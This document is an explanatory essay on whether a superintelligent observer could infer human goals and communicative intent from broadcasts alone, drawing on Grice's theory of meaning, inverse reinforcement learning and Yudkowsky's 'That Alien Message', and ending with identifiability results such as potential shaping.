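# Whether a Superintelligence Could Infer Human Goals and Communicative Intent from Our Broadcasts

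## The question, and the terms needed to state it

Could an outside observer learn what people mean, and what they want, from their radio, television and text alone? Discussions of the problem usually assume that the observer is a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans, and that it receives everything people broadcast but cannot ask questions. A broadcast here is any human output that an observer receives but cannot reply to or influence. Passive observation is learning only from what others happen to produce, without questions, experiments or replies. Although the setting is science fiction, the problem has a practical counterpart, because some AI researchers hope to teach their systems human values from records of human behaviour.

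A much-quoted doubt about learning language from broadcasts comes from *Story of Your Life* (Chiang, 1998), the source of the film *Arrival*. An army colonel brings a tape of alien speech to a linguist, Louise Banks. She tells him that no amount of tape would let her learn the language, because she would need to ask a native speaker questions and hold a conversation. The colonel replies that, by her reasoning, aliens could not have learned human languages from our broadcasts either. Banks doubts that they could without teaching material designed for non-humans or contact with a human. With either, they could learn a lot from television, but otherwise "they wouldn't have a starting point".

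One reader raised this on Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for people who invent fictional worlds. In the post, *"Alien" superintelligence learning human languages*, the reader imagines an artificial superintelligence aboard a probe in Earth orbit that has monitored every broadcast since the first, and asks whether it would need an elementary grammar book. The reader quotes what Banks says about teaching material but omits her alternative, contact with a human. The omission matters because Banks doubts that broadcasts contain enough evidence. A more intelligent listener can learn more from a recording but may still lack whatever the recording leaves out. Banks thinks broadcasts become useful once an observer has some initial grasp of the language, and much of the dispute is over whether a superintelligence could gain that grasp on its own.

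### Content, intent and goals

The reader asked only about language, but an observer that had mastered English would still have many other things to find out, as an advertisement shows.

Tanaka (1989), in *The Language of Advertising*, discusses a Goodyear tyre advertisement that the critic Judith Williamson had analysed earlier. It shows a car on a jetty, apparently in the middle of a braking test. An observer might want to know what the advertisement says, which is roughly that these tyres stop a car when it counts. That is its content. The observer might want to know what the advertiser was trying to get people to do, namely buy Goodyear tyres. That is the intent behind it. Or the observer might want to know what the people responsible wanted out of life. The copywriter may have been after a promotion, the photographer an early finish and the shareholders a comfortable retirement, and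 the picture of the jetty contains none of this. (It also has no single sender, which is true of a great deal of what humans transmit.)

The content of an utterance does not determine the speaker's intent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a passenger in a crowded subway says "You're standing on my foot". A perfect translation would convey only where the other person is standing, but the passenger most likely wants them to move. In another example from the entry, "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat, and a listener who understands every word may still not know which.

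Communicative intent does not determine goals, since a copywriter who loves tyres and one who only needs the money can write the same advertisement with the same intent. An observer also need not infer the three in order. For example, silent footage of people running out of a burning building makes it fairly clear that they want to escape.

Communicative intent has a stricter definition, which comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning* (1957), Grice uses examples to distinguish communicating with an audience from merely influencing it. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect B intends to produce a belief, but he has not told the detective anything. For Grice, intending the audience to recognise that intention is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John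 is dead, and no doubt wants her to see that he wants this. But she can tell that John is dead from the head alone, and Grice is unwilling to say that Herod *meant* anything by presenting it.

Grice illustrates communicative intent by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If Mr X is shown a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, he will grow suspicious whatever he thinks of the person showing it, and he would do so even if he had found it lying about. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. Communicative intent is therefore the effect a speaker is trying to have on an audience by getting the audience to recognise that aim.

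Communicative intent does not require words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes a driver who flashes her lights at an oncoming car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to treat that recognition as part of his reason for believing it.

Philosophers have since found counterexamples and proposed repairs. In 1968 Grice changed the intended effect, so that someone who states a fact wants the hearer to think the speaker believes it, and someone who gives an order wants the hearer to form an intention to act. Stephen Schiffer dropped the demand that recognition serve as a reason and instead required the speaker's intention to be common knowledge between speaker and audience, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. On either account, an eavesdropper is trying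 to recover an intention aimed at somebody else. On Schiffer's account, that intention also depends on what the speaker and the intended audience both knew.

The tyre advertisement shows how much the strict definition leaves out. For Grice, only the speaker's primary intention belongs to what the speaker means. If a speaker gives someone information in the hope that he will act on it, that action is not part of the meaning. So an advertiser who reports a braking test in the hope of selling tyres has not, strictly, meant that anyone should buy them, though one who ends with "buy Goodyear" has. Advertisers also conceal some of their aims, and Tanaka devotes a chapter to this partial suppression of intentions. Williamson observed that the tyre advertisement never states that the tyre is as strong as the jetty. Viewers make that connection themselves. An observer could therefore recover every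 openly communicated intention in a century of television and still miss many of the advertisers' aims.

According to Grice, people work out what a speaker means mostly from context. When a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, for example, they know he does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes, Grice adds, they ask the speaker afterwards, but a passive observer cannot do that.

### Goals in mathematical form

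The terms for describing goals come from computer science and economics. A policy is the complete rule that determines which action an agent chooses in each situation, whether or not the agent knows the rule. A reward function expresses as a number how much the agent wants each outcome or action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as r(s, a), the payoff from taking action *a* in state *s*. They assume that the agent tries to maximise the sum of these payoffs over time, with later payoffs counting for less.

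Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for the process, including its errors, that turns what an agent wants (its reward function, *R*) into what it does (its policy, π). They write this as p(R) = π, where *p* is the planner. If two people want equally badly to lose weight, but only one of them can walk past a bakery without going in, they have nearly the same reward function but different planners.

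Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour, which is all an observer sees, to the reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and posed it for optimal behaviour, meaning that the agent's planner makes no mistakes. Economists had already been doing something very similar, called dynamic discrete choice. One of their applications shows why the reward function is useful even to someone with a good description of the behaviour, since goals carry over to situations that the records do not cover. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past behaviour alone is little guide to what Danes would do under a lower one. As Rawat and Rust explain, a model of what car buyers want can at least be used to make a prediction.

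Many reward functions will usually fit the same records, so the observer also needs a way to rank them. One candidate is a simplicity prior, which formalizes Occam's razor by giving hypotheses with shorter descriptions more probability before the observer considers the evidence. The length used is usually that of the shortest computer program that would print the description.

Inverse planning puts these pieces into a calculation. It infers an agent's goals, and in fuller versions its beliefs, using a model of how agents plan together with Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the formula, which for a single action comes to:

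P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal)

The left side is the probability of the goal once the observer has seen the action. P(goal), the prior, is the probability of the goal before the observer sees the action. P(action | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer computes the right side for every goal on its list and rescales the results to add up to 1.

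The last factor requires a model of how people choose. The usual assumption is that they are noisily rational, which means they choose better options more often. The probability that they choose an option is proportional to the exponential of its value.

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(b × value of the action under that goal)

The number *b* sets how reliable the agent is. At *b* = 0 it picks at random, and as *b* grows it comes closer to always taking the best option.

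Suppose a woman steps out of her front door and can turn left, towards the bakery, or right, towards the post office. The observer considers the two destinations equally likely, so each has a prior of 0.5. A turn is worth 2 to the woman if it leads to the place she wants and 0 if it does not, and b = 1. She turns left. The probability of that turn was exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 if she wanted the bakery, and 1 / 8.39 = 0.12 if she wanted the post office. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.44 and 0.06, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the observer's updated probabilities, 0.88 for the bakery and 0.12 for the post office.

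Changing the numbers shows what the answer depends on. A second, similar choice in favour of the bakery would raise its probability to 0.98. With *b* = 0.5, the first turn raises the probability only to 0.73, and with *b* = 0 the turn has no effect. An observer who had begun by giving the bakery one chance in ten would finish at 0.45 and still slightly favour the post office. Adding 10 to every value changes nothing, since only the differences between values matter. The woman's left turn was the only evidence, and the observer supplied the list of goals, the priors, the values and *b*. One of the main points in dispute is what happens to the 0.88 when the observer does not know how rational she is.

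Later papers keep the same formula but change its inputs. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies it to animated characters, starting from equal probabilities and updating after every move. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives a higher prior to goals that are closer to the agent. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers beliefs along with goals, which is sensible because a man who opens an empty fridge may want milk and wrongly think he has some. The formula also extends to speech if the observer treats an utterance as an action chosen for its effect. The NIPE paper acknowledges a known weakness of noisy rationality, which is that it allows for random slips but not for mistakes that people repeatedly make in the same direction.

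Human observers seem to reason in roughly this way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants videos of dots moving through a maze with three marked destinations, and told them the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. When the video paused, participants rated how likely each destination was. If an alien walked around a middle wall that had a gap in it, participants lowered their rating for the destination straight through the gap, apparently reasoning that an alien going there would have taken the shortcut. The best inverse planning model, which let aliens occasionally change goals, had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings.

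That figure makes the theory look slightly better than it is. A crude rule that considered only the alien's latest step reached 0.96, and its predictions differed from the theory's mainly on trials where the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. The correlation also measures agreement with other people's guesses, not success at inferring a real alien's goals. And the experimenters had told participants that the aliens had goals, that walls stopped them, and which three places to consider, while the probe in orbit has been told none of this.

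### Four positions

One position is that a capable enough observer could infer human goals from recordings alone, because such a large record of what people say and do contains enough structure to reveal them. Armstrong and Mindermann defend a second position, that behaviour does not determine goals, however capable the observer. They argue that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour given a suitable planner, and that a preference for simple explanations does not single out the right pair of planner and reward function. A third position is that signals alone do not carry what speakers mean, because speakers rely on common ground, which is what both parties take for granted and leave unsaid. A fourth, close to Banks's own, is that an observer must be able to take part by asking questions, trying out replies and finding out when it has gone wrong.

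## The view that a capable enough observer could work out human goals from recordings

The best-known case for this view is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. He wanted to show how much more a mind could learn from its observations than people do, and he cast humanity as the superintelligence. In the story, the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. Stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, timed so that one change reaches Earth every second. Each star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so each change supplies one bit. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when Earth has received 4,194,304 bits.

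The scientists don't know the code, so they begin by looking for repetition. Each run of 32 bits closely resembles the next, which suggests that 32 bits make a unit. The message starts roughly repeating itself at the 16,385th bit, which suggests rows of 512 units, since 512 × 32 = 16,384. The message is therefore a grid 512 units wide and 256 high. Neighbouring units resemble each other more closely along the rows than down the columns, so the grid is probably not an ordinary flat picture, where direction would make no difference.

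After years of work, two explanations remain. One is that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space, projected onto a flat surface. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step under a fixed rule. To guard against theories tailored to the data, people show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

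A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits rule out the automaton and fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space. Physicists work out laws for these movements, revise them heavily after the third grid, and find that the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Millennia later, people realize that some of the objects are extending tentacles, moving other objects around and making signs. The narrator explains that the signs are meant to teach people to say "rock".

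An observer of human television could follow the same route without knowing English. It would work out the picture format from repetition, recognize solid three-dimensional objects in the pictures, and then notice that some of those objects walk about and pick up others. As with the people leaving the burning building, the observer could understand some of what it saw long before it could read a caption.

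Yudkowsky describes the physics in detail but covers the last step of the story, working out the senders' purpose, in a few lines. He never explains how anyone knows that the tentacles are teaching and not, say, trading. The senders also designed their message for strangers, by handling a rock and making the sign for it. This gives Yudkowsky's scientists the starting point that Banks, the linguist in Chiang's story, thought broadcasts lacked. Very little television teaches words this way, apart from some programmes for toddlers. The story's psychologists begin guessing at the aliens' minds from the grids alone, but humanity learns much of what it knows about alien psychology after the aliens explain how to signal back.

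### How much a bit can reveal

Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data can support only so many conclusions. The limit he gives is that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that each hypothesis firmly predicts either a bright star or a dim one, and that the hypotheses predicting "bright" hold a share *p* of the probability. A bright star, which has probability *p*, eliminates the other 1 − p. A dim star, which has probability 1 − p, eliminates *p*. The expected loss is

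p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is never more than one half and reaches it only at p = 0.5. A surprising bit can do better than half. At p = 0.9 a dim star would eliminate 90 per cent of the probability, but it has only one chance in ten of appearing, and the expected loss is just 18 per cent.

This limit is very high. Twenty ideally informative bits could single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and the first grid could in principle single out one from a set so large that its size is a number with more than a million digits. Yudkowsky complains that people who hear that a limit exists assume it must be near what humans manage.

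The ideal behind his argument is Solomonoff induction, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Each program gets a starting weight of 2^(−L), where *L* is its length in bits. This is a simplicity prior, since each extra bit halves the weight. The observer discards every program whose output contradicts the data, rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, and predicts the next bit from the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both reproduce the data, the shorter one gets 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight.

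No real machine could use this method, because it requires infinite computing power. It is also a method for predicting data, while the observer of human broadcasts needs to work out goals. A short program that reproduced a century of television would presumably have to model whatever makes people act as they do, but no part of it would have to be labelled "goals". Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not single out the right goals, and their argument applies even to an observer with unlimited computing power.

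Human broadcasts contain plenty of bits. An hour of video at 5 megabits a second comes to 18 billion bits, which is about 4,300 times the size of the first grid and would have taken the stars about 570 years to send.

But most of those bits are about pixels. Yudkowsky himself gives two reasons why a count of raw bits can mislead. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation across the worlds the observer considers probable. Consider again the woman who turns left towards the bakery. A ten-second clip of her contains 50 million bits, nearly all of them about paving stones, brickwork and the colour of her coat. With the numbers used earlier, where her turn raised the probability of the bakery from 0.5 to 0.88, the turn supplies slightly less than half a bit about where she is going. Filming it in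 higher definition would multiply the 50 million and leave the half bit alone. (Her shopping bag might add something.)

Broadcasts may still contain enough information about human goals. A century of television shows many people making many choices, and even half a bit of information from each would soon add up. But if some feature of human goals could be different without changing any recording, no amount of video would reveal it.

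### Shared concepts and the human record

An observer could work out human goals more easily if it already thought in terms of objects, causes and goals. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that any intelligent alien would think this way, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. The concept of a thing helps it manage space and materials, and the concept of a goal helps it manage time. Minsky saw no alternatives that would evolve as easily.

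Minsky supported this with what he called the sparseness principle, that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. The idea came partly from an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out Turing machines, minimal computers defined by a short table of rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. All the machines that did anything interesting made a string of symbols one longer, over and over, which is in effect counting. Minsky concluded that any mind searching through simple ideas would soon find exactly the same arithmetic as ours.

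Minsky's explanation is that there are few short sets of rules and a vast number of possible worlds of consequences, so most small changes to the consequences have no short set of rules behind them. He asks the reader to try leaving out the number 4. If 2 plus 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once arithmetic works again, the reader has only renamed the numbers. He suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals were isolated in the same way.

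If Minsky was right, the probe in orbit could start from the assumption that humans have goals, but it would still have to work out what those goals are. Minsky conceded that "at some point sparseness has to fail", because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. Weddings, unlike counting, take thousands of forms. He called his arguments very weak and made them about aliens who were motivated to cooperate in a conversation. He also allowed that they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, so they may not apply to a superintelligence.

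The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, is optimistic for a more direct reason: the human record is largely about people doing things and other people reacting to them. In a soap opera, a man reads his wife's letters, she finds out and throws him out of the house, and he spends three episodes apologising. An observer who saw only the man reading the letters would know little about what either of them valued. Her anger is evidence about what she wants, and his apologies are evidence that he thinks he made a mistake. The apologies are particularly useful because the hard part of inferring goals from behaviour is separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

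The apology is also behaviour that needs interpreting, since he may be sorry only that she caught him. The actor playing him also has his own goals, which probably include delivering his lines correctly. But Russell's point does correct the impression left by counting pixels. People chose what to film and write about, and they mostly chose other people, so broadcasts are not a random sample of the physical world.

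### The falling apple

Yudkowsky concluded from his story that a superintelligence attached to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. A computational physicist who writes as titotal responded to this claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023).

According to the critique, the observer would learn a great deal from the first few frames. Two pictures of a slightly rotated apple could suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could suggest acceleration. But the returns diminish quickly. Once the observer is confident that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing.

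The frames also lack the evidence the observer would need to choose between theories. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly drift together because the attraction between them is only a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes each apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall with Newton's theory, an observer that had never heard of the Earth would have to suppose an unseen object roughly 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground exerts a constant force, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is a reasonable guess, since Einstein began from the likeness between gravity and acceleration. To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure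 to keep out draughts, and a webcam would not record such an experiment by accident.

titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The apple and the grass that illustrate the article are computer graphics, and the software behind them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Television poses the same problem on a large scale, since an observer would have to work out that cartoons, special effects and murder mysteries follow different rules from the news.

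Some readers defended Yudkowsky on the grounds that he had said only that the observer would consider general relativity, not that it would prefer it, and that a superintelligence could consider far more hypotheses at once than a person can. Some also thought general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind familiar with the mathematics of curved space. Its equations are short, though computing with them is laborious, and a simplicity prior measures a theory's length, not its running time. titotal found this hard to believe of an observer with only three frames, for whom *F = mg*, force equals mass times a constant, would work just as well.

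Both sides had overlooked that an observer needs more than the laws of physics to predict a picture. It also needs an account of how those laws lead to these particular pixels, including the camera, the planet and the existence of apples. Readers disagreed about how long this account would be, and nobody had a calculation to settle it. One argued that it would be much longer than the laws themselves, so a simplicity prior might prefer more complicated laws if they shortened the account. Another guessed that it would fit into about a megabyte, and that a gigabyte of video could be enough to learn both the laws and the account.

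The apple example matters most for human goals when the observer has to explain how those goals led to the recording. A scriptwriter's goals affect the pixels on a screen through the scriptwriter's own errors of judgement, then through a producer, actors, an editor and a camera. An observer can fit the same pixels by assuming slightly different goals and slightly different links between goals and pixels.

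titotal's argument succeeds against the claim about three frames. It does less damage to the claim about a century of broadcasts, as titotal more or less admits by saying that no real AI would be so constrained. The probe has no need to repeat Cavendish's experiment, because physics lectures describe it. Broadcasts also report experiments that people have carried out on each other, from taste tests to psychology trials. What survives is the principle that observations have to be fit for their purpose, and that intelligence cannot make up for the lack of one that is.

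### Decoding without a sender

In the summer of 2022, a contest tested part of Yudkowsky's story on real people. Contestants received a binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA. They had two weeks to describe the process that had generated it, and they solved it in two days.

The file contained 2,095 numbers produced by a short program from the starting values 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The program worked along the list two numbers at a time. If both had absolute values below 2, it multiplied them and added 1, subtracted each from the other, and appended the three results to the list. Otherwise it appended half of the first number and moved along by one. For instance, it produced 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15 from −0.5 and 0.65. One contestant recognised that the file used a standard computer format for decimal numbers. Others noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones and that pairs such as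 −1.15 and 1.15 kept appearing. The winner used these clues to write a program that reproduced the file exactly.

The organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence, but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The file used the same number format as the contestants' own computers and recorded every step of the process, whereas a real signal would more likely contain a few measurements of something much larger.

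The contest has a more basic limitation as a test of inferring goals, because nothing in the file had any goals. The organiser wanted to find out whether minds with limited computing power could do what Yudkowsky described, but the contestants learned this from the announcement, which was in English. They could reconstruct the program perfectly and still find no trace of this purpose.

A harder successor, *Challenge* (2022), asked for a short program that would generate another file. The hidden program was about as long as the solution to the first puzzle and used only whole-number arithmetic, simple logic and lists, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author expected to be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and by May 2024 nobody had posted a solution beneath it. Few people may have tried, since one commenter thought many had used up their enthusiasm on the first contest. Still,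 the two puzzles illustrate a gap in the argument from Solomonoff induction, which is that a short program can be very hard to find. The ideal observer starts with every short program, whereas a real superintelligence would have to search for the right one.

One reader of the second puzzle suggested hiding an ordinary photograph in an invented format, to see how long people would take to discover that it showed a tiger. That test would be closer to the orbiting probe's situation, but finding the tiger would reveal only what the picture showed, not why anyone had sent it.

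### Relearning physics from old records

Computer programs have been inferring laws from recordings for some time, with mixed results. *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) reports that researchers spent decades getting programs to rediscover textbook laws from clean data "arranged to make the patterns pop out" before the programs could find new relationships in real data. Columbia Engineering (2022) described a program that analyzed video of physical systems and searched for the smallest set of variables needed to describe their motion. This is close to what Yudkowsky's scientists do with the grids, except that the researchers chose informative systems to film.

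*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding trial: give an AI system only the knowledge that preceded a great discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a version in February 2026 with a cutoff of 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity. The test is relevant here because the system has to learn from a fixed record and cannot run new experiments.

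*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on the first attempts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model on text from before 1900 and described to it some physical effects that people could already observe then. When asked to explain the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, for which Einstein won his Nobel Prize. But the model did not build on the idea, and it mostly imitated how old texts discuss physics.

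In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. They tested whether it could learn to program in Python, a language invented some sixty years later, from a few examples. It solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Its best solution turned a function that encoded a cipher into one that decoded it by changing a single plus to a minus.

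Later knowledge also leaks into these models. The model that Levine and colleagues describe could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking about 2,344 historical events from before and after the cutoff. A right answer about a later event suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is evidence against one only if the model can recall earlier events when asked. Leaks would make a model look more inventive than it is, so they do not explain the failures.

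A separate experiment points to a different weakness. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned from them, but it came up with a different, wrong law for each system. An observer of human behaviour could make the same mistake, forming one theory of what people want at work and another of what they want at home, each good enough to predict the recordings from that setting.

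In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind offers an explanation for failures of this sort. He distinguishes deduction, which draws consequences from premises, from abduction, which invents a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. He thinks language models could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but that they cannot come up with such assumptions themselves. Before 1915, the only known anomaly in Newton's theory was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have had little reason to look for a new theory of space and time. Likewise, an observer that already predicted human behaviour well would have little reason to revise a mistaken account of human goals.

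Zahavy's claim that language models are incapable of abduction now looks too strong. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, reports that OpenAI's newest model forms its own hypotheses about open historical problems and researches them from beginning to end. History is a good comparison because historians cannot question the dead, just as an observer with only recordings could not question us. But the model was trained on modern human writing, so it already had much of the knowledge that an alien observer would have to work out. The failures of the models trained on old texts are also weak evidence about a superintelligence, since those models are small even by the standards of 2026.

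Relativity is also an imperfect analogy for human goals, because no text from before 1911 states the general theory, while people constantly say what they want. To infer goals, the observer may need less of Einstein's inventiveness and more skill in judging when to believe what people say they want.

AI's recent successes in mathematics do not show that it could infer human goals from recordings. Humphries lists a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in November. Finding these proofs took invention, but a proof starts from axioms that mathematicians already accept, and a program called Lean can check every step of the Riemann proof even though no human expert yet understands it. An observer of human broadcasts has no agreed axioms about what people want or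 how often they make mistakes, so it could reason flawlessly and still reach different conclusions depending on what it assumed. If it assumed that people generally choose what is best for them, it would conclude from a century of cigarette advertising and smoking on screen that they wanted to smoke, but if it assumed that they are easily tempted into things they regret, it might conclude from the same footage that many of them wanted to stop.

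## The view that behaviour does not fix goals, however capable the observer

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer with two rival accounts of the cigarette footage could watch every smoker who ever lived and be no closer to choosing between the accounts. Researchers had already found milder ambiguities in what behaviour reveals about goals. Some of these are harmless, and others disappear once the observer has seen people in enough different circumstances.

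### Different rewards, same behaviour

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that the simplest source of ambiguity is a reward function that gives every action the same reward, which makes all behaviour optimal. An observer that looked only for goals under which human behaviour was optimal could therefore conclude that people want nothing. Assuming that people are noisily rational rules this out, because someone who wanted nothing would then choose at random, and people don't.

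Changing the scale of a reward function, for instance by doubling every reward, also leaves the best action unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this ambiguity as harmless because the order of preference stays the same. With noisily rational people, however, a change of scale can be offset by a change in reliability. The woman's left turn towards the bakery has the same probability, 0.88, whether the bakery is worth 2 to her and her reliability *b* is 1, or it is worth 4 and *b* is 0.5. The same problem arises in *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which infers people's beliefs from their choices between two answers. The reward for a correct answer and the amount of noise enter the calculation only as a ratio, so the analysis has to take the reward as known. An observer therefore can't tell whether someone wants something a lot but chooses carelessly, or wants it less and chooses carefully,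 which would matter if it had to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

A more serious ambiguity arises because people often act for the sake of what happens later. Suppose a man with toothache can go to the dentist or stay at home, and staying at home is worth 0 to him. On one account, the visit is unpleasant and worth −5, but a day without pain afterwards is worth 10. If he values the next day at 0.9 of its full worth, going is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. On the other account, he enjoys the dentist's chair, which is worth 4, and doesn't care about the next day. Both accounts predict that he will go with the same probability, so even a thousand films of him going to the dentist would not show which is correct.

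The general version of this trick is called potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(*s*) for each situation *s*. Two reward functions then produce the same behaviour if

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

for every situation *s* and action *a*. Here s′ is the situation that comes next, E is the average over the possibilities, and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. In the dentist case, Φ is 10 for the day without pain and 0 for everything else. The first account charges the man 9 more for the visit than the second does, and pays him 10 more the day after, which is worth exactly 9 at the time of the visit.

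*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states the theorem that describes this ambiguity completely. If the observer knows how the environment works, knows the discount factor γ, and knows that the agent is noisily rational, two reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for economic models in 2002, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gave the corresponding result for machine learning.

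The "only if" helps the observer by ruling out every other ambiguity, but Cao and colleagues show by counting that the remaining ambiguity is still large. With *n* situations and *k* actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers free. In a world of 1,000 situations and three actions, the observer would be looking for 3,000 rewards, but even unlimited data would give it only 2,000 equations.

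Rawat and Rust note that an observer can always find one member of the family easily, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This reward function fits the behaviour perfectly, but it describes an agent that wants, at each moment, to do whatever it usually does, and gains nothing from the consequences. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. An observer who applied these methods to the man with toothache would conclude that he likes going to the dentist.

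Some methods do return a single answer. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to choose one of the reward functions that fit the behaviour, and prove how quickly an estimate of it improves with data. They say that this selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity.

### Watching people in different circumstances

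The two accounts of the dentist give different values for going when the treatment or the patient changes. If half of the dentist's treatments fail, going is worth −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5 on the first account, so the man would slightly prefer to stay at home. On the second account it is still worth 4. For a patient who counted tomorrow at only 0.5 of its value, going would be worth 0 on the first account and 4 on the second.

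Cao and colleagues proved that this works in general. If two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or live in sufficiently different environments, their behaviour fixes the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for "sufficiently different" that a computer can run. The unknowns are how good it is to be in each situation in each environment, so there are 2n unknowns for two environments with *n* situations each. The observer arranges the two environments' transition probabilities in a matrix and checks that its rank, the number of independent constraints it contains, is 2n − 1, which leaves only the harmless constant undetermined.

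According to Amin and Singh, an experimenter who can build any environment, such as a maze with movable walls, needs only a few environments to infer an agent's goals. A superintelligence watching our broadcasts can't change the environments it sees. But a century of broadcasts shows people in war and peace, and in rich and poor countries, so it might find enough variety there.

The difficulty with relying on this variety is that the theorems require the agents in the different environments to want the same things, and a family in wartime may not want what a family in peacetime wants. The observer would have to assume that their goals are the same, or use the behaviour it is trying to explain to work out how they differ.

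The other difficulty is that nobody can influence some features of the world. Rolland and colleagues proved that if part of the environment changes regardless of what people do, an observer cannot determine the reward function, however many agents it watches in however many environments. For example, adding 5 to the reward for every action on a sunny day would not change anybody's choices, because nobody can make the sun come out. An observer could learn from people's choices that they prefer the beach to the cinema when it is sunny, but not how much they enjoy the sunshine itself.

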